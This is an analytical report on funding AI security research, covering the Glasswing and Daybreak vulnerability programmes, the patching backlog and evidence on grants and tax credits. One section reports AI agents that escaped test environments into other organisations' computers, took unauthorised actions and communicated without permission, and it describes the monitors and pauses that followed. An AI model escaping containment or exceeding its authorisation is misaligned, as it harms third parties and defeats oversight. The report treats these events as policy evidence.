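Zhang thinks attacks are easier to publish because researchers have less to prove. A researcher who breaks one version of one model has a result, and each new model is another target. Someone who proposes a defence has to show that it works on many models, doesn't make them much less useful, and holds up against attackers who know about it. Even then, a later paper may break it. Some defences also interfere with one another. For example, a method that makes a model more robust may weaken its privacy. Many defences also need engineering that a university can't easily do. A laboratory can steal a model by measuring a chip with ordinary equipment, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip.

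Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so publications probably understate how much defensive work there is. Zhang accepts that a young field may need to understand attacks before it can stop them, but finds this argument less convincing for attacks that researchers have studied for years, because the gap persisted as the field grew. A further objection is that good defences may already exist but be too slow or expensive to use. In that case, a government would get more from paying engineers to adapt them than from paying for more papers. Zhang doesn't say which incentives would work best.

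### What researchers and funders say

The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA asked researchers and funders what holds back independent research on AI-enabled cyber risks. They held a meeting in Paris in February 2026 and invited written answers until May. Their white paper draws on people in ten countries but does not give the number of participants.

Researchers complained that calls for proposals cover either AI development or cybersecurity operations, and that reviewers from one field misjudge work that spans both. Some found their projects too applied for research funding but too immature for deployment funding. They also need access to the most capable models, which developers can withdraw, and enough computing power to test them properly. Models do better on cyber tasks when the tester spends more on computing, so a poorly funded team will underestimate what an attacker could do with them.

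Grants are slow as well. One American philanthropic funder said the first payment would come five months after the call at best. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. A team that planned its tests around the models available when the call opened might therefore begin testing when new models can handle tasks twice as long.

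These answers are useful descriptions of what goes wrong, but they can't show how common the problems are. People who had trouble getting money had more reason to reply. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026), the questionnaire for researchers, also asked for "the most significant obstacles" to funding without first asking whether there were any. The two organisations have an interest in the result, since they conclude that coordinating funding better matters more than increasing it, and they invite funders to join a coalition they lead. The complaint about reviewers does have some outside support, as a 2016 study in *Nature* found that interdisciplinary proposals win funding less often.

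### Why the ratio is a poor guide

According to the white paper, roughly $1 goes to philanthropically funded safety and security research for every $400 invested in AI capabilities. Its note puts capabilities investment at hundreds of billions of dollars and the philanthropic funding at about $200 million. But 400 times $200 million is only $80 billion, so the ratio should be at least twice as large. The 400-to-1 ratio also leaves out government and company spending on defence.

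Other measures give very different ratios. If we measure capabilities spending by the four technology companies' capital spending of about $730 billion, it is about 3,650 times philanthropic research funding, 260 times spending on products that secure AI, and 14 times spending on everything Gartner calls AI cybersecurity. Whether defence spending is growing faster than capabilities spending also depends on the measure. Spending on products that secure AI is growing faster than the 47 per cent that Gartner forecast for all AI spending in 2026, but no faster than the four companies' capital spending, which rose 84 per cent in the year to the third quarter.

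A more serious problem is that no economic theory makes the right amount of defence a fixed share of capabilities spending. Gordon and Loeb's formula for the best security budget, for instance, does not include the cost of building the system. If the price of AI chips halved, developers could train the same models for less and the ratio of defence to capabilities spending would rise, though nobody would be safer. Even if possible losses grew in proportion to capabilities spending, the best security budget in that model would grow only roughly with the square root of those losses, so that ratio would fall even if everyone spent the right amount.

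Most capital spending on capabilities goes on equipment and buildings, while most spending on security research pays for people. Alphabet told investors that about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter was on servers and networking, which generally last six years, and the rest was on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the data centres last 20 years on average, $100 billion of assets bought in those proportions would be used up at about $13 billion a year, whereas $100 billion of salaries pays for one year's work. A shortage of people may also limit what money for defence can buy. The white paper describes researchers who know both machine learning and practical security as rare, and says AI companies attract them with higher pay. Part of a sudden increase in grants might go towards raising their salaries.

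The largest amount missing from these figures is probably what frontier AI companies spend on security, which they don't publish. If Anthropic spent 3 per cent of its research and development budget on security, that would have been about $290 million in the first half of 2026, more than all philanthropic funding for AI safety and security research in a year. The true share could be much higher or lower.

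Some spending also serves both defence and capabilities. According to the white paper, Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, found more than a thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in under a month. Its training cost counts as capabilities spending, but defenders can use its findings to fix the software, and an attacker with a similar model could exploit the same vulnerabilities to break in. Training a model to ignore malicious instructions is defensive work, but it also makes the model easier to sell to banks.

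### Better measures of a shortfall

A funder could learn more about unmet need from the good proposals it turns down. Suppose reviewers judge 60 proposals excellent, each costs $500,000, and the funder has money for only 20. The other 40 would be $20 million of worthwhile work left unfunded after one call, minus whatever other funders support. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA asked funders about their success rates and whether they had tried bridge funding for highly rated proposals that missed out, but the white paper doesn't report the answers.

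This measure has weaknesses too. Reviewers often disagree, and the white paper cites a study of American medical grants in which their agreement was close to chance. Researchers also told the consultation that they fit their projects to existing calls. If nobody opens a call for work on hijacked AI agents, there may be no rejected proposals on the subject, even if the research is badly needed.

The number of known flaws that remain unfixed is a closer measure of what an attacker can use. If testers report 1,000 serious flaws in open-source software and its maintainers fix 300 within three months, the other 700 are a reason to pay for maintenance. For AI systems, a government could rerun published attacks on current products every few months and record how many still work. It would then need to find out which have a fix that vendors haven't installed and which, like prompt injection, still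 need research. The share of flaws fixed and the time each fix takes are better guides than the size of the backlog, which also grows when people search harder.

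## What do AI companies and their customers already pay for?

Frontier AI companies don't publish their security budgets, but they have announced some of what they pay for. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered defenders cheap or free use of models that find software vulnerabilities. The companies valued the two offers at up to $1.1 billion together, and no law required either. These offers are the best evidence that the market is responding without public money.

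Nearly all of this help uses AI to defend browsers, operating systems and banking software against cyberattacks, and does not directly protect AI systems.

### Project Glasswing

Early in 2026, Anthropic found that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It decided not to sell the model to everyone. In April it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

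Anthropic promised the group up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $4 million to organizations that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Of this, $2.5 million went to the Linux Foundation for two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (those rated high or critical). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These are all the companies' own figures, and Anthropic chose which partners to mention.

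Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas fixes to open-source software usually depend on volunteers. This fits Gordon and Loeb's model, in which a company pays to avoid its own losses.

### Daybreak

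OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as a direct challenge to Mythos, with more open but still controlled access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that OpenAI's commercial models block most cybersecurity requests, and that Daybreak removes many of the filters for approved users.

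Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, provided its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards. Red provides specialised models for riskier work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, as Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. Security companies and consultancies can also build the models into what they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists CrowdStrike, Cisco, Accenture and more than a dozen others. These companies' customers get the results but no direct access to the models.

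In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wants defenders to use within six months (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority. By then, OpenAI counted about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces on Daybreak. The largest promise grew tenfold in the five months after Glasswing began, so rivalry seems to have increased the supply of help.

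### What a credit is worth

A credit lets its holder use a model without paying, and companies usually value credits at list price. After its credits ran out, a Glasswing member would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. For example, a scan of one program that read 20 million tokens and wrote 2 million would cost $750 at list price, so $100 million would pay for about 133,000 such scans. If each scan cost Anthropic $250 to run, the credits would cost it about $33 million. The cost could be nearer the list price when computers are scarce, because each free scan would replace one that Anthropic could have sold. It would be lower if members didn't use all their credits, since the promise was for "up to" $100 million.

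The $4 million was cash, so the recipients could spend it on wages. It would pay 20 engineers $200,000 each for a year. Recipients can't use credits to pay anyone to check a report or write to the people who run an affected system.

OpenAI's $1 billion is harder to value. OpenAI gave no list price against which to measure the discount, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. The total also includes training and support, which take staff time, but OpenAI didn't say what share they make up. Organisations have to apply, and OpenAI warns in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* that applying guarantees neither money nor access.

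Many of the intended recipients also have few staff to act on what the models find. The Next Web observes that a rural water authority with a better scanner still has the same two engineers. OpenAI plans to train some of these users, but a utility with nobody to spare for security would gain little from it.

### Why the companies pay

One motive for spending on security is to keep permission to sell powerful models, because the US government has shown that it can interrupt sales. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic disabled customers' access to Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, after the administration applied export controls to it. Both companies are also preparing to sell shares to the public, which, in The Next Web's view, gives them a reason to show investors visible safeguards.

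The programmes also bring in business. OpenAI offers verified US government bodies Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price and Daybreak Red at the full price. If a city would have paid $100,000 for Blue anyway, the discount saves it $50,000 but adds no protection. If the city would otherwise have bought nothing, the discount may lead to new security work, and OpenAI earns $50,000. A utility that organises its work around Daybreak may keep paying when the subsidy ends. In October, Anthropic likewise moved Glasswing's members into a tier of its wider access programme for security professionals.

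The companies also want to help shape the rules. Anthropic planned for Glasswing to produce recommendations on disclosing and patching vulnerabilities, and possibly on standards for regulated industries. It invited other AI companies to help set standards, though it suggested an independent body might eventually take over this work. Anthropic has knowledge of these models that regulators need, but it would also benefit from a standard that its own products already meet.

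A selfish motive affects who gets help, though it doesn't make the work less useful. A company that hopes for future sales has more reason to subsidise a bank than to subsidise a volunteer who will never be able to pay.

### Finding flaws outran fixing them

Volunteer maintainers have struggled to keep up with Glasswing. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real flaws and 62 per cent were serious. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

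Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched. The programme was less than two months old, so the average couldn't have included flaws that take six months to fix.

Anthropic keeps both a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings, which makes the later record confusing. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted the dashboard in May. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed the ledger since. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) covers September, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) covers the start of November. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a newer total. The ledger rows in this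 table leave out duplicates and withdrawn reports.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's record | Flaws reported to maintainers | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Dashboard | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | Ledger | 2,298 | 202 |
| 2 November | Ledger | 5,083 | 217 |
| 30 November (date of article) | Programme total, probably from the dashboard | 5,087 | 629 |

According to the ledger, maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws in the two months to November, while the number waiting more than doubled. The ledger probably undercounts fixes, because Anthropic updates it only in occasional batches. Garrity found that it showed 202 patches in September, when the dashboard already showed 421. On the more favourable count, the share fixed doubled from 6 to 12 per cent between May and November, but the number still unfixed tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

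Maintainers also have to sort important reports from trivial ones. Among the flaws in the ledger with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent serious and maintainers only 51.3 per cent, according to Garrity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 19 of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities and that he had confirmed six, all of low severity. Volunteers have to spend time checking the false reports too.

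Anthropic can't check everything itself either. By October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It began to offer maintainers a free scanner whose findings they check themselves, and had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. During the delay, other people discover the same flaws, and the number of duplicates listed in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November.

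Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's claims, because it withholds the details of most unfixed flaws to avoid helping attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this in June in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), where he also called the project a public relations success and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. VulnCheck has since found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that the rest were harmless, since some owners may have patched them in time.

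The pressure on maintainers will probably grow. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic makes it public. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, another soon will too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. It promises to send a patch or workaround where it can, and to agree on a pace before sending one project many reports. But maintainers had already missed the 90-day deadline for some serious flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) notes that Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, plans to reach 30 days a year later.

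The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that efforts to secure open-source software by finding flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether projects can respond. A rough calculation suggests that fixing the flaws would be cheap compared with finding them. If each of the 4,500 unfixed flaws took a paid engineer two days, 40 engineers could fix them all in a year for about $8 million. That is twice what Anthropic donated in cash and less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's commitment. The real cost could be several times higher, because few people know each project's code well enough to change it safely, and new reports keep arriving. A shared clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, such as the federal one, could help remove duplicate reports, but someone would still have to write the patches.

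AI companies pay for some of the work of fixing software flaws. OpenAI's Daybreak includes Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. AI may also get better at writing patches, but a maintainer would still need to check that a patch removes the flaw without breaking software that depends on the old behaviour.

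### What customers can't compare

Customers also buy protection for AI systems themselves, in the fast-growing market that Gartner tracks, but they have little information to help them choose a model. Anthropic supported two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well models exploit flaws in software. They don't measure how often a hidden instruction would hijack an AI agent, which a bank needs to know if it wants an agent to read its customers' email.

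Suppose one developer reports that 2 per cent of prompt injections succeed against its model and another reports 5 per cent. The lower rate is evidence of a safer model only if both developers tried equally clever attacks, gave their agents similar tools and counted success in the same way. A developer that hires better attackers will get a worse score. Developers that test honestly may therefore lose customers unless someone runs the same test on both models.

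Start-ups that protect other companies' models also face the risk that a new model will make their product unnecessary. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million on a filter against prompt injection and would earn $8 million a year from it. Over three years it would earn $24 million, but if such a model came out after one year, it would lose $2 million. Customers would be better off with the new model, but the risk could still stop investors from funding protection that today's models need.

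Model developers also compete directly with security companies. When Anthropic launched an earlier code-scanning tool, TechInformed reported an immediate effect on the shares of several cybersecurity and developer-tool companies. Defending against prompt injection may be a safer business than code scanning, since prompt injection has no complete fix and customers will probably want several layers of defence. Products that work with any developer's model should last longer than products that patch a weakness in a single model.

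### Tests that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' computers during security tests. These incidents show how carefully the companies guarded against harm to third parties, though they were not attacks by outsiders on AI systems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models were running without their usual safeguards so testers could measure what they could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on the environment's settings to contain the models, and usually reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI's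 agents escaped from a sealed environment through a flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links one outside testing firm to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The companies were slow to notice. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that its earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen its models communicating without permission, but nobody passed on how serious this was.

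Afterwards, Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person, and it told outside testers to isolate their systems and check them before each test. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed the tests and most of the training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026) and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

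Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move resulted from a security drive that began in early April, before Anthropic knew of any incident, though ITPro presented it as a new step in August. Anthropic had concluded that well-resourced attackers would want to steal Mythos. It cut the number of accounts with access to model weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and paused work on most new product features. By early summer, most of the teams had met their targets and could return to their old work.

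Anthropic spent heavily on security before any known harm, but mainly to protect its own property and customers. By its own account, that work missed model testing, especially testing by outside contractors, where a failure could hurt organisations that had no dealings with Anthropic. This fits the argument that companies underinvest when third parties bear the loss, but one company's experience can't prove that argument, and Anthropic may have just overlooked the risk.

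The pauses came only after harm, and it's hard to say whether they happened because customers might leave, because Congress was asking questions, or because both companies were preparing to list their shares. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for its own incidents. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents promptly might have had the same effect sooner, at little public cost.

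Anthropic doesn't think that separate decisions by each company are enough. It supports a verifiable industry-wide agreement on the pace of development, to prevent competitors from cutting corners on safety in order to keep up. Such an agreement would also slow Anthropic's rivals, so the company has a stake in the proposal. But voluntary pauses do put the company that stops at a disadvantage, because its competitors can keep training.

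## Do grants and tax credits raise private spending or replace it?

The company in the Gordon-Loeb example spends about $532,000 on security, although about $1.165 million would be best for the company and outsiders combined. Outsiders would bear three-quarters of the loss from a successful attack, so a government could raise spending to that level by paying three-quarters of the company's security costs. Each dollar of protection would then cost the company 25 cents. It would keep spending until another dollar of protection saved it only 25 cents, which happens at $1.165 million.

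This subsidy would cost taxpayers about $874,000 but add only about $632,000 of spending, because the government would also pay 75 per cent of the $532,000 that the company would have spent anyway. If the government paid the same rate only on spending above $532,000, the company would have the same incentive to spend $1.165 million, and the cost to taxpayers would fall to about $474,000.

A fixed grant could be cheaper still. If the company received it only for spending the full $1.165 million, the grant would need to be only slightly more than the $316,000 the company would lose on the extra protection.

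| Subsidy | Public cost | Extra security spending per public dollar | What the government must know about the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent of all security spending | $874,000 | $0.72 | What it spends |
| 75 per cent of spending above the old level | $474,000 | $1.33 | What it spends, and what it would have spent otherwise |
| Fixed grant for reaching $1.165 million | $316,000 | $2.00 | Its expected losses, and how far spending reduces them |

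The most expensive subsidy may still be worth paying. About $399,000 of it replaces the company's own money, but that sum goes to the company's owners, and the loss to society comes from raising the taxes. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage by discouraging work and investment, the $874,000 subsidy does about $262,000 of damage, while the extra protection is worth $632,000 more than it costs. However, a government with a fixed budget could help nearly twice as many companies if it paid only for the increase in spending.

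To subsidise only extra spending, a government would have to know what each company would have spent without the subsidy, and companies that apply gain by understating their plans. Last year's spending is a poor estimate in a growing market. Gartner expected spending on products that secure AI to grow by 83 per cent in 2026. If the company in the example spent $532,000 last year and already planned to increase that by 83 per cent, a 75 per cent subsidy on the increase would pay it about $331,000 for spending it would have done anyway.

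Using last year's spending as the baseline also weakens the incentive. An extra dollar spent this year earns the company 75 cents but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's payment by 75 cents. A company that expects to keep claiming gains little except the use of the money for a year.

### Old spending under a new name

Companies can also collect a subsidy by relabelling other spending as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a scheme that lowered a company's tax rate if its research spending reached a set share of sales. Before 2008, reaching 5 per cent cut the rate from 33 to 15 per cent. A company with sales of 100 million yuan and profits of 10 million could save 1.8 million yuan in tax by raising its reported research spending from 4.9 million to 5 million.

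Many companies reported spending just above the threshold. Chinese accounts record research under administrative expenses, so Chen and colleagues looked at the rest of that category and found that it dropped sharply at the same point. Some companies had apparently relabelled ordinary office costs as research. The scheme led to more real research, but they estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of the research spending that companies reported.

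Suppose the company in the example claimed the 75 per cent subsidy on $1.165 million, and the same share of that was relabelled. Its real security spending would be about $883,000, so the government would pay $874,000 for about $351,000 of additional protection. The Chinese share may be a poor guide to other countries, but other spending is easy to relabel as security. An AI developer could plausibly count backups, general reliability testing, or training that makes a model better at following its users' instructions.

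In other simulations by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary tax credit did better when companies had little reason to relabel. A threshold could do better when relabelling was common, because auditors could concentrate on the companies that crossed it. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a government could audit all of them, but it couldn't audit every business that uses an AI agent.

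### Small grants to young companies

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compares applicants who narrowly won awards from the US Department of Energy's small-business research programme with applicants who narrowly lost. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and the number of winners does not depend on the ranking. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser are therefore likely to be similar, so any large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the award. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

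An early-stage award, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. In a 2014 draft of the same study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell found that an award raised this chance from 10 to 19 per cent. At that rate, 11 awards costing about $1.7 million in total would lead to one more company with venture funding. The awards helped companies that were short of money the most.

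The programme's second award, of about $1 million, did much less. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her work for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that its only measurable effect was a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40 per cent of the first-stage winners didn't apply for it, and those with venture capital were especially unlikely to apply. The rules excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors, which probably kept out some of the best candidates. Larger companies that won many awards seemed to use them in place of private money.

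*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to examine whether a government should specify what it wants. The US Air Force had long invited small companies to solve narrow problems, such as finding a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Evaluators scored both kinds of application in the same way.

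Among 2,283 companies that had never won a small-business research award, winning an open competition raised the chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though the award was $150,000, compared with $50,000 in the open competition. It did make companies more likely to win further small-business research awards.

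Howell and colleagues conclude that openness itself helps, partly because companies know of uses for their technology that officials have never considered. Open competitions did attract younger companies, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Conventional awards also led to more patenting when their topics were less narrow.

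This is a good argument for open calls in AI security, where officials often can't describe the solution in advance. They might ask for a better filter against malicious prompts when a start-up has found a way to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. But the Air Force winners had a possible customer in the military, and often a commercial market too. A start-up that makes a tool for volunteer software maintainers may have neither, so a small grant is less likely to bring in investors.

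Some of the most important work may also need more money than small grants provide. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security on their importance and on whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on expected progress, including controlling access to AI systems, managing the keys that protect model weights, and securing the supply chain. Each of the survey's 105 areas received only about five ratings on average, so some scores rest on three or four opinions. Still, the result makes sense, because protecting weights from a determined thief requires changes throughout a data centre that a start-up with $150,000 can't make.

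### Work that other people can use

A grant can greatly benefit other inventors even if the recipient spends no more of its own money than before. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* used differences in how US states match Department of Energy grants to estimate this effect. For every patent that grant recipients produced, other people produced three more that drew on the work, about 60 per cent of them in the United States. Many were in quite different fields of technology.

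Patents are a poor measure of security, because developers keep many defences secret and researchers publish others for anyone to use. Evidence on university research may be more relevant. NBER describes a study of 22 American universities in which a cut in federal funding nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up but doubled the chance of being an inventor on a patent. Affected researchers also published less. These changes happened partly because researchers turned to private funders, who had more reason to keep the results for themselves.

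Public funding can make security research more widely available even when it only replaces private funding, a benefit that a count of total spending would miss. Suppose a government gives a university $1 million to study backdoors in AI models, and a developer that was about to fund the same team withdraws its $1 million. Total spending is unchanged, but if the developer would have kept the resulting method secret and the university publishes it, every other developer can now use it.

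### Defence research

Public money for large, established industries might be more likely than grants to young companies to replace private spending. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using 23 years of data on 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Governments may give more to struggling industries, so a simple comparison of public and private research spending would mislead. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in national defence budgets. US military research spending rose under President Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for reasons that had little to do with how any one industry was doing. These changes affected aerospace far more than textiles. If private research spending in aerospace rose relative to other industries when military research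 spending increased, the public money was probably the cause.

In Moretti and colleagues' preferred estimate, 10 per cent more publicly funded research led to 5.2 per cent more privately funded research in the same industry the following year. For the American aerospace industry in 2002, they estimate that about $3.03 billion of defence research led to another $1.95 billion of private research. By that estimate, each public dollar raised total research spending by about $1.64. A separate estimate for French industries was lower, with a 10 per cent increase in public funding leading to about 3.5 per cent more private research.

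Companies might have increased their research simply because they expected the military to buy more aircraft. To check, Moretti and colleagues looked at military wages and non-research purchases, which should also rise when the military expects to buy more. Neither predicted private research spending, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't completely rule it out.

Applying the percentages to AI security would be a mistake. Suppose companies spend $2 billion a year on AI security research and the government spends $50 million. A 10 per cent increase in public money would be $5 million, and a 5.2 per cent increase in private money would be $104 million. That is about $21 for every additional public dollar, which is hard to believe. The estimate is more useful where the government already pays for a large part of the research, as in aerospace.

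Public funding can attract private spending when it covers a large fixed cost, such as a laboratory that companies can also use for their own projects. It tends to replace private spending when both compete for the same few specialists. In AI security, a shared computing cluster for testing attacks on large models could make research cheaper for many companies, but grants that mostly pay salaries may just move scarce researchers from one employer to another.

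### Tax relief for research

In August 2008, Britain doubled the size limits for its more generous research tax relief. A company with up to €86 million in assets could deduct an additional 75 per cent of its research spending from its taxable profits, while most larger companies could deduct only an additional 30 per cent. At a tax rate of 28 per cent, spending £100,000 on research would save the smaller company £21,000 on top of the ordinary deduction, and the larger one £8,400. The relief applied to all qualifying research, not just to increases over earlier years.

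*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) compared companies just below the new limit with those just above it, based on their assets in 2007, before most had a reason to adjust their size to qualify. The relief raised patenting by about 76 per cent, or about 0.05 patents per company, from a very low average of 0.066 before the change. Companies working on similar technology also patented more. By a rough calculation, the scheme led to about $2 of private research for every $1 it cost taxpayers between 2006 and 2011.

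*Evaluation of the Research and Development Tax Relief for SMEs* (Devnani, Ladher and Robin, 2020), a study for the British tax authority, reached a less favourable result. It estimated how much companies increased their research when the relief became more generous. Each £1 of lost tax led to between £0.75 and £1.28 of research by profitable companies, and between £0.60 and £1.00 by loss-making companies that took the relief as cash. In a survey, 71 per cent of claimants said a rate 10 percentage points higher wouldn't change their research spending.

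The two studies covered different companies. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked at companies near the size limit and found the strongest response among those likely to be short of money. Devnani and colleagues left out companies that started doing research because of the relief, which would lower their estimate. They also found that recent increases in the rate had done less than earlier ones. A government planning a new credit should probably not count on $2 for every $1, since the first companies to respond may be the ones that most needed help.

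Frontier AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on research, so a lack of money is unlikely to be holding back their security work. A tax credit for all of their security work would mainly pay for work they had already planned. There is better evidence for a credit limited to smaller companies, provided that those without profits can take it as cash. Otherwise, many AI security start-ups would get nothing until they had tax to pay.

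Research relief also leaves out much of the work that prevents attacks. The British scheme covers projects that aim to advance science or technology, so a company that invents a defence for AI agents could qualify, but a hospital that installs it could not. If the main problem is that businesses don't use protection they can already buy, a research credit subsidises the wrong companies.

### Subsidies for cybersecurity

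Maryland has used tax credits to encourage people to invest in local cybersecurity companies and small businesses to buy those companies' products. Research on credits for angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, gives little reason to expect much from the investment credit. NBER reports that such credits in US states increased the number of angel investments by about 18 per cent but didn't appear to produce more high-tech companies or jobs. Investors often claimed the credits for deals they would have made anyway, some of them in companies run by relatives. Professional investors largely ignored the credits because they cared more about finding one huge success than about saving some tax.

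A credit for buyers at least reaches businesses that need protection. But if it covers only local products, a bakery could claim it for switching from an out-of-state security product to an equally good one from Maryland, which would give the local company a customer without making the bakery any safer.

Electricity regulators can subsidise security through customers' bills. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States, issued Order 893, which lets utilities earn a return on some voluntary cybersecurity spending. Normally they would recover only the cost. If a utility spent $1 million on network monitoring and recovered it in equal parts over five years, with an 8 per cent return on the amount customers still owed, customers would pay $240,000 on top of the $1 million.

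Restricting the incentive to voluntary spending keeps customers from paying extra for measures that other rules already require. But a utility that already planned to buy the monitoring can still apply, so a high number of applications would not show that the incentive had made utilities more secure.

In 2016 the European Union signed a research partnership agreement with the cybersecurity industry and expected companies to add their own investment to its grants. Companies could count research they had already planned, so a large private contribution would not show that the partnership had drawn in new money.

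### Does the money prevent break-ins?

These grant and tax studies counted patents, contracts, investment and research spending, which researchers can find in public records or tax data. None measured successful attacks, which companies often keep quiet and sometimes never discover. A subsidy for better monitoring could even increase recorded attacks, because companies would notice ones they had previously missed.

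Successful attacks are also too rare for most programmes to study their effect on them. In the worked example, the subsidy cuts the chance of a successful attack from 6.3 to 3.2 per cent. A researcher would need about 700 companies with the subsidy and 700 similar ones without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. A broad tax credit might reach that many companies, but a programme that makes 30 grants a year would take more than two decades.

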